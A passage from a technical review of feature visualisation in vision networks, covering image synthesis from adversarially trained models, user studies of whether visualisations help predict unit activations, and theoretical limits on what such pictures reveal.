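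There is less evidence that later work kept using the synthetic images themselves. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) interprets a feature by collecting the pairs of images and texts that activate it most. It also maps the vision network's attention over the images, but it does not generate new ones.

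## Image synthesis from adversarially trained networks

Blurring, random shifts, fixed wave strengths and image generators all reduce noise by restricting the picture. Adversarial training instead changes how the network learns, so that plain gradient ascent no longer ends in noise. The ascent then needs no image prior, so whatever appears in the picture must come from the network or the starting image.

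### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on photographs x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after someone has altered each photograph in the most damaging way:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training photographs, δ is the change to a photograph, and ε is the largest norm δ may have. For each photograph, the computer first takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the loss, then one ordinary gradient descent step on the weights to lower the loss for the altered photograph.

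Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 this way, taking seven steps on the pixels for every step on the weights, with ε = 3. A change with a norm of 3, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about two of 256 levels. The changes of 0.007 per input in the earlier weighted-sum example have a norm of 2.7, so this network was trained to withstand attacks of that size.

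Adversarial training changes which features a network learns. Suppose two classes differ in a faint pattern, with a strength of 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, and in a bold pattern, with strengths of 5 and −5. The faint pattern always indicates the right class, and the bold one does so in 90% of photographs. A change of norm 3 can turn 0.5 into −2.5, but it can only reduce 5 to 2. Ordinary training will therefore favour the faint pattern because it is more reliable, while adversarial training will favour the bold one even though it indicates the wrong class in 10% of photographs.

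The real network was also less accurate on unaltered images, with a top-1 accuracy of 57.9% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Under attack, its accuracy was 35.2%, while the ordinary network's fell to 0.1%.

Adversarial training also constrains the gradients that image synthesis follows. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Ordinary training measures the loss only at the photographs themselves, while adversarial training also measures it at slightly altered versions of them, which limits how the loss can change nearby. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face.

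### Inversion and feature images without a prior

Engstrom and colleagues inverted the last layer before the class scores. If R(x) is the list of that layer's activations, they started from one photograph, x₁, and looked for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where x₂ is a different photograph. This is Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective without either of its penalties. With the ordinary network, the result had nearly the same activations as x₂ but still looked like x₁. With the robust network, it looked like x₂, though not in every detail, and it did so from different starting photographs and from noise. The method also worked for photographs from classes that were missing from the training set.

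The researchers limited how far the image could move from x₁ to test whether the robust network only makes the search travel further before it finds the same kind of noise. The ordinary network's activations came close to the target within a small distance. The robust network's activations did so only when the limit was far larger than the ε used in training, and even images that matched the target poorly already had some visible features of x₂.

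For feature visualisation, the researchers used 200 steps of gradient ascent to raise one activation in the same layer, with no blur, jitter or change of coordinates. Units in the robust network gave recognisable patterns that stayed the same across starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that activated those units most. The ordinary network gave abstract patterns, or images that had hardly changed. By stopping the ascent early, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph of something else.

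The researchers picked many of the units and photographs at random, which avoids the problem with the gorilla pictures, whose settings people had chosen by eye. But they did not ask anyone to identify the patterns. Most of the published examples also come from a simplified dataset with nine groups of animals, although they report nearly identical results for all of ImageNet.

They also visualised an ordinary VGG-16 with jitter and rotation. The pictures improved but remained much harder to recognise than the robust network's. The priors may have been too weak, or single units in the last layer of an ordinary network may not represent anything a person would recognise. If the second explanation is right, no prior could make pictures of those units both accurate and recognisable.

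### Class images and their scores

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues generated images of a chosen class by adjusting each image over 60 steps to lower the classifier's loss for that class. They used no penalty or generator. The results contain recognisable animals and objects, and the paper shows random samples.

But the starting images do supply some information. For each class, the team calculated the average of its photographs and how their pixels vary together, at a quarter of full resolution, then drew random images with the same statistics. These seeds look like blurry patches of colour. The ascent could then change each image by a norm of at most 40, or about 26 brightness levels per colour value if the change were spread evenly. Some of the colour and coarse layout in a finished image may therefore come from the seed,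 so these class images are weaker evidence about the network than the feature images that started from noise.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their pictures with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the activations that generated pictures produce in a network with those that real photographs produce.

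| Source of the ImageNet pictures | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | – |

The two measures give conflicting results, and the team's explanation is convincing. The generated pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often carry over to other classifiers, so those classifiers label them confidently whether or not they look real. FID is the better measure of realism here, and the robust classifier was far behind on it. Diao and Hong (2025) go further in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, writing that adversarial training lacks generative ability. This matters little for studying a network, since an unrealistic picture can still show what raises a class score.

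More recent work shows that the clarity depends on how robust the network is. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and stopped each ascent as soon as the network gave a class a probability of 90%. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images vary. If λ_j is the variance in direction j, the measure is

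d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

which equals 2 if the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other. For an ordinary ResNet-50, d was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while photographs of a single class have a value of about 20. Almost any direction in image space thus contains images that the network confidently accepts.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures with 3,072 numbers each, d fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. A network that withstood 43% of attacks still produced only noise. Recognisable images appeared only in networks that withstood 60% or more, and only for a few classes, such as dogs, horses and deer. Stopping at 90% probably makes this test harsher than the earlier ones, because a longer ascent gives a faint pattern time to develop.

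### Style transfer with ResNets

Style transfer is another way to compare ordinary and robust networks. Replacing VGG with an ordinary ResNet usually spoils the result. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, suspected that ResNets respond more than VGG to faint patterns that people can't see, so matching their Gram matrices doesn't produce a visible style. Nakano ran the same program with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with the robust one from Engstrom and colleagues, and picked the best settings for each image by hand. The robust network did far better, producing pictures close to VGG-19's but with more noise and a visible grid.

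This left VGG's success unexplained, because VGG is only slightly more robust than an ordinary ResNet. AlexNet is more robust than VGG, yet it had a poor reputation for style transfer. In a reply published with the article, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues report that AlexNet works if one uses its early layers, though the images have checkerboard patterns. They also found that the choice of network matters much more for the style loss than for the content loss, for which an ordinary ResNet was good enough.

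They therefore measured the robustness of single layers. For each layer, they took the largest change in activations that a small change to the image can cause and divided it by the usual distance between the activations of two photographs. By this measure, the early layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Consistent with this, style transfer from one layer at a time worked with the early layers of VGG but failed with the late ones, and it worked to some extent with every layer of the robust ResNet.

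Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, blame the architecture instead. They argue that a ResNet's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, produce feature maps with low entropy, in which a few large activations dominate. For example, a map with activations (10, 1, 1) contributes 10² + 1² + 1² = 102 to its own Gram entry, and 98% of that comes from one position. A new image can nearly match the entry by matching the activation at that position, even if it differs at the other two. To even out the activations, they pass them through a softmax function.

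Neither explanation can be complete. Nakano's robust network kept its residual connections, so they don't rule out good style transfer. The softmax remedy leaves the network's weights unchanged, so adversarial training isn't necessary either. Nakano also mentions a third remedy, optimising the picture in Fourier coordinates with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Adversarial training might work partly by evening out the activations. Measuring the entropy of the robust ResNet's feature maps would test this.

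### Direct ascent synthesis and its prior

The Fourier remedy leaves the network alone and changes the search, and so does direct ascent synthesis, the method Fort and Whitaker used to make volcanoes and winter streets from CLIP. They write the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

where P_r is a layer of r by r pixels that the program enlarges to full size, and tanh keeps the colours within range. DeepDream's octaves use one size after another, whereas here all sizes change together.

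The layer with the highest resolution can produce any image by itself, so the formula excludes no images. Like Fourier coordinates, it changes how fast different patterns grow. Nearly all the layers can contribute to a broad shape, but only the finest can contribute to a detail one pixel wide, so broad shapes grow much faster during the program's 100 steps.

Fort and Whitaker call this a "multi-resolution prior". Random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models used at once gave the pictures some structure, but they became coherent only with the layers. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) likewise describes its random changes to the image as priors.

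Without such help, the images that CLIP matches to a description are mostly noise. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images with a cosine similarity to a description of at least 0.6, though real photographs typically reach only about 0.3. They found such images even for a string of random letters, and every sample looked like noise. The volcanoes therefore look natural because of the prior. Their content, like that of the beetle pictures, still has to come from the network, but the wording of the prompts shaped it too. For many pictures, Fort and Whitaker added phrases such as "volumetric lighting" to improve the rendering and steered the images away from "multiple exposure" to avoid several overlapping scenes.

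Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to Gemma 3, a model that processes both text and images. They recorded a layer's activations for a word such as "Jupiter", subtracted the average for 100 other words, and optimised an image to produce activations in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 to name what the image showed. When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons in images made from the first layer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four seasons. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals.

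When GPT-5 recognises an image, that is still good evidence that the word and the image have related activations, because GPT-5 played no part in making the image. Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5 recognised almost no images from Gemma's middle layers, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may be too restrictive and could hide a real match. They also gave more weight to the centre of the image to encourage a single object there, so the composition is weak evidence about Gemma. GPT-5 is also an imperfect substitute for a human viewer. Feather and colleagues found that other networks' recognition of a synthetic image closely tracks people's, but many of the Gemma images that GPT-5 recognised would be hard for people to identify.

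### Which network the picture describes

Adversarial training also contains a human assumption. Engstrom and colleagues call it a prior on features, chosen because people ignore small changes to an image. This assumption affects the weights instead of the picture, so the picture can be faithful to the network that produced it, but it can't be assumed to describe an ordinary network with the same architecture. Given the two accuracies, the ordinary ResNet-50 must be right and the robust one wrong on at least 18% of the test photographs. If the ordinary network relies on a faint pattern for those, the robust network's pictures won't show it, because adversarial training discouraged its use.

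Robust networks can also learn irrelevant associations. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, using a version of adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel separately. The network did not behave as expected when they used it to turn zebras into horses, apparently because it associated horses with blue sky.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such networks agree with people. They used BigGAN to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two robust classifiers would confidently choose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick one of the two classes. The four classifiers agreed with people in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. The average had to be 50%, since every answer agrees with exactly one classifier of the pair, but one of the four could have done much better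 than the rest, and none did.

Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks agreed with people more often.

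## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its visualisation?

Researchers judged most of the pictures described so far by eye, but a picture can look clear and still mislead. A stricter test is whether it helps a person predict which new images will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test for units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

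### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial showed two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a channel of GoogLeNet very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Participants had to pick the one with the strong activation. In some trials they saw only this pair. In the rest, they also saw nine reference images with very high activations for that channel and nine with very low ones beside the pair. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or dataset examples.

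Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images, 92% with photographs from the dataset, and little more than the 50% expected by chance with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

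In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, the gap was wider, with scores of 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the experts. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, the scores fell to about 65% and 73% respectively.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. They add that synthetic images are supposed to be more precise because they need not look like photographs, but that this precision did not help here. Their reply is good for practical purposes, but someone could still choose correctly by matching the general look of the photographs without working out what the unit detects.

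### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, made such matching harder. It used two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If a synthetic image shows what causes a unit to respond, people should be able to use it to identify which part of the photograph matters.

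The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one type of reference image:

| Help available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture of both, or examples blurred except for the key region | 66–67% |

All the reference images helped a little, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage over the others. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

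Even the 60% scored without references is above chance, probably because people can guess some answers without knowing anything about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would give 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. People shown the synthetic images scored only about four points higher than these rules would.

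The earlier finding that people predict a unit's response better with MACO's pictures comes from a version of this task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 174 people and three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The older synthetic images of Olah and colleagues did not help significantly more than no images. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. A better way of making the pictures can evidently improve people's predictions, but the experiment did not include dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures are more useful than photographs.

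### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to understand because they have more units and could give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million captioned images. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

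Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to predict. With dataset examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Units in ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, were harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples for all nine networks. They helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which is consistent with the clearer images such networks produce. But even for the adversarially trained network, dataset examples were far more helpful.

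These scores come from the easiest possible trials, with photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs. Even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, and accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most, but had learned little about its ordinary behaviour. The same limitation led Cammarata and colleagues to study curve detectors at every level of activation.

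### Pictures tuned to look meaningful

An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, objects that researchers adjust their programs until the pictures make sense to them, keeping a new penalty or transformation only if the results look clearer. The essay compares this to analysing an experiment in many ways and reporting whichever analysis gives a significant result. Such exploration can suggest ideas, but it can't also test whether units detect things people understand.

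The objection is convincing when someone infers from clear pictures, such as the gorilla pictures, that a network has clear features. It is weaker against using a finished method to study a new unit. A method tuned only for looks could have left people guessing, with 50% accuracy, but on GoogLeNet people reached 82% with it. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between channels hand-picked for their clear pictures and channels chosen at random.

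The tuning may still have favoured GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed the method mainly on that network. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they could not revisit every other choice. Unsuitable settings may therefore explain some of the poor results with synthetic images from newer networks.

Ratings of a visualisation's appearance do not show whether it helps people predict a unit's behaviour. In their user study of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked people to score pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected a set of reference images and how interpretable they were. VITAL is designed to imitate the activations of reference photographs, so its pictures should score well even if they do not help with prediction.

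### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-photograph task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program uses DreamSim, a network trained to estimate how similar two images look to people. For each photograph, the program takes the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones.

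Suppose photograph A has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and photograph B has 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so the program is more likely to choose A. A formula turns the gap of 0.4 into a probability of choosing A. The unit's score is the average probability of the right choice over 20 such trials.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82, given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 before any person had seen them. A new group of 236 people found the predicted easy units easier than randomly chosen ones, and the predicted hard units harder.

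Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet scored highest. The tuning of synthetic images can't explain its lead, because the reference images were dataset examples. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within a single ResNet-50, the score peaked after the first pass through the training data and then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

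*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a somewhat different pattern using measures of how clear and consistent a unit's dataset examples are, which it checked against user studies. Vision transformers usually scored lower, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The relation between accuracy and interpretability therefore seems to depend on the measure and the networks compared.

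DreamSim predicts human results by comparing how images look, with no information about the unit apart from the reference images. A person could also choose the correct images by comparing them, without being able to say what the unit detects.

### Guessing by elimination

People can also succeed by ruling out the wrong photograph. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, they can choose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

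The earlier study had put the ResNet-50 ahead of the transformer, by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on how one corrects for guessing. If people understand the unit in a share u of the trials and succeed at the baseline rate b in the rest, their accuracy is a = u + (1 − u)b. Solving for u gives (a − b)/(1 − b), which is about 57% for both networks. The control clearly removes the ResNet-50's lead, but it is less clear that the transformer is ahead.

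To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine dataset examples and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 people.

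On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels had a median score of 86. Four models of the same size with broader training scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. The description task gave broadly similar results. Features active in a small area were easier to understand than those spread over the whole image. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them, so confidence is a poor guide to how well people understand a feature.

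So newer models still have no advantage, even after sparse autoencoders separate mixed units. But every participant saw synthetic images and photographs together, so the study doesn't show how much the synthetic images contributed.

### Separating causes from correlates

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that it is meant to show what causes a unit to respond, which people rarely need to know for the two-photograph task. In the earlier example of a bird on a branch, a synthetic image should show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. But if nearly all the photographs that activate a bird detector also show branches, a person who looks only for branches will usually choose correctly. People can therefore score well using dataset examples that suggest the wrong cause.

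The task with covered squares was meant to test whether people understand what causes a unit to respond, and photographs had no advantage in it. However, one large square can hide both a dog's eye and much of its fur, so the task may be too coarse to show which of them matters. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the squares limit the task's precision.

A visualisation can also suggest a hypothesis to test in another way, as the road in the synthetic image for the "car" direction did. Such cases show that the method can work, but not how often it leads to a correct hypothesis or whether photographs would have suggested the same one.

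*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to testing this. It used pairs of photographs that a network represents as very similar but that differ strongly in one sparse autoencoder feature, which makes general resemblance less helpful. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, had to predict which photograph activated the feature more.

Some trials also included edited images. The researchers weakened or strengthened the feature in a photograph's activations, then used a trained decoder to turn the changed activations back into a picture. This method is closer to inversion than to activation maximisation, but it also shows how the picture changes when only the feature changes. In one example, the feature could have represented pale tail feathers, a tail's pose or a bird in flight, judging from the photographs, but in the edited images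 the tail turned white.

The table gives the accuracy for features of DINOv3:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both sets of photographs, plus edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

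The edited images raised accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars, where small details matter, and slightly lowered it on ImageNet. Weakly activating photographs helped much more. The editing changed the feature in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, so a more accurate method might help more. Gu and colleagues did not include images made by activation maximisation, so a direct comparison on such closely matched photographs would be worth doing, preferably with people as well as a language model.

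## Are synthetic images processed like natural ones?

The tests with people measured whether a picture helps someone predict a unit's response. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the network itself to find out whether a synthetic image of a cat raises the "cat" score by activating the same units as a photograph of a cat. If it activates different units, even a clear picture may be a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats.

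### The similarity check

The researchers used the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to make pictures for units in the last layer of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), because the intended class of each of those units is known. They then ran the pictures through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those that photographs produce.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts each list of activations by size and checks how well the two orders agree. The raw number is hard to interpret, because two photographs of cats never match perfectly and any two photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it:

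score = (s − d) / (c − d)

Here s is the average correlation between a class's synthetic images and its photographs, c is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. If c were 0.4, d 0.2 and s 0.22, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that synthetic images of cats resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that the synthetic images resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

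The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, since a picture can have unusual edges and colours and still show a cat. But the scores stayed low well into the middle of the network, where units that respond to parts such as paws or wings should react to a good picture of a cat or an aeroplane.

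The full set of comparisons would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers sampled ten classes at random and made ten pictures of each. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The scaled score is less reliable where c and d are close, because the divisor is then very small. The researchers left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01.

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed simply because they look unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated c and d with two other collections, one of new photographs of the ImageNet classes and one of photographs of objects outside those classes. Even in the second collection, photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than the synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar objects alone therefore do not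 explain the low scores. However, both collections contain only photographs, and the researchers accept that synthetic images may be much further from the training data.

The experiment tested only one network and one way of making pictures. *Probing the Probes* cites the result as a finding about convolutional networks in general, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

Even a picture that passed the check could be a poor explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs that always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, although the cow has nothing to do with the unit's response. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, and they too can show things that have nothing to do with its response.

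### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The researchers also worked out how much a perfect visualisation could tell anyone. They treated a unit as a function f that gives each image x an activation between 0 and 1. They then asked whether someone who knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, can predict f(x) for a different image.

A guess halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that, without strong assumptions about f, no rule for predicting activations from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

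Two units that look at a single pixel show why. The pixel's value x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the units compute

A(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 · max(0, x − 0.5)

B(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 · max(0, x − 0.5)

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

As the pixel brightens from black to white, unit A's response stays low and then climbs steeply, while unit B's climbs immediately and then levels off. The responses are equal only for black and white pixels. Gradient ascent turns the pixel white for both units and gradient descent turns it black, so their visualisations are identical. But for a mid-grey pixel, A barely responds and B is almost at its maximum. Any single prediction of both units' responses to that pixel must be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them, and sharper bends in the curves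 can bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for several kinds of function. The columns show whether someone with a perfect visualisation can reliably predict the activation for a new image.

| What one knows about the unit | Exactly | Approximately | Whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
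| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex or made of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

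The last two rows are exceptions because a constant unit gives the same activation for every image and two points determine a straight line.

The rule for straight lines fails once there is a second pixel. The units 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ and 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). But a plain white patch gives the first unit an activation of 0.9 and the second only 0.1. The first mostly measures how bright the left pixel is, and the second how dark the right one is. Calling either an edge detector would be misleading, even though the earlier edge detector, 2x₁ − x₂, has the same best image when pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

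This ambiguity depends on how one limits the image. If the limit is on the norm, as in the 2009 work of Erhan and colleagues, the image that most activates a unit is proportional to its weights. The two pixels would then be in the ratio 9 to −1 for the first unit and 1 to −9 for the second, so the images would distinguish the units. Geirhos and colleagues agree that a regulariser could remove the ambiguity in the affine case. But units deep in a network are not weighted sums of pixels, so this solution does not apply to them.

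The row about a known limit is relevant to adversarially trained networks. The activations of units A and B both rise up to 1.8 times as fast as the pixel value. If we knew that the activation could never rise faster than the pixel value, only the straight line from 0 to 1 would fit. Networks that are robust to small changes tend to have a lower limit of this kind, which is a theoretical reason to trust their pictures more. But adversarial training may not lower the limit far enough for the guarantee to hold.

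### How much this rules out

The theorem shows that misleading units can exist, but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so we can't assume training would never find them. They leave open how common such units are, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

The theorem is therefore compatible with people's success on GoogLeNet, because their guesses may fit the units that ImageNet training happens to produce. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a person looking at a visualisation cannot know in advance whether it belongs to such a unit or to a misleading one.

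That is true of the visualisation alone, but few researchers rely only on it. In the two-pixel example, measuring the response to a plain white patch as well would distinguish the two units. The work on curve detectors combined synthetic images with six other kinds of evidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself.

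Geirhos and colleagues reply that their result extends to the five or ten most activating photographs, because two simple functions can share all of those peaks and still differ nearby. This is correct, but the standard is extremely strict. No finite number of measurements can determine what an unrestricted function does between them, so the same objection would apply to almost any experiment. In practice, each further test rules out some of the alternatives.

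The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, the researchers took 84 units of Inception-V1 for which they had results from people. Starting from strongly activating photographs, they ran gradient ascent and measured how much its direction turned from one step to the next. The less it turned at the start, the better people had done on that unit, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the correlation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure of straightness showed no relation to people's performance. They call the evidence preliminary.

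The similarity check is the more damaging result because it concerns an unaltered network and pictures that researchers use. It gives a reason to doubt that a class picture shows how the network classifies a photograph, but such a picture can still be useful. In *Probing the Probes*, for instance, the picture for "car" included a road, which pointed to a flaw that a separate experiment confirmed.

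Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualisations to explore and suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. Visualisations are also weak evidence for an outside auditor, because a model's builder can make them show almost anything while barely changing the model's accuracy (from 69.1% to 68.7% in one demonstration).

### Newer methods and the check

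Geirhos and colleagues also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the similarity check on it. *Feature Accentuation* does so. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the activation of the chosen unit and h gives the activations of an earlier layer. The second term is the distance from inversion, and it keeps the new image close to the photograph as the network represents it. Both images go through the same random crops and noise at each step. If λ is too high the photograph hardly changes, and if λ is zero the result drifts towards an ordinary visualisation.

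With a suitable λ, the accentuated images for a class passed the check, while conventional visualisations failed again. On average, the accentuated images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. This is not very surprising, since the method starts with a photograph and penalises departures from that photograph's activations.

The same work shows why passing isn't enough. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed substantially, although that class was among those the iguana activated least. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal. The researchers therefore add a map of the regions that matter to the unit and hide the changes elsewhere.

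VITAL, which copies the distribution of activations in reference photographs, should also come closer to natural processing. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic pictures of five dog breeds with photographs, using the activations just before the class scores. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right breed's photographs, while those made with the Fourier method clustered together, far from any photograph. In Inception-V1, however, similarity had already risen in the last layers, so a comparison there can't show whether the middle layers also respond naturally.

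Their results also show that a ResNet-50 often misclassifies ordinary class pictures made from its own class scores. It assigned the intended class to only 21% of the Fourier pictures, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. The ascent had raised the intended class's score, but it had evidently raised other classes' scores too.

### Synthetic images shown to living brains

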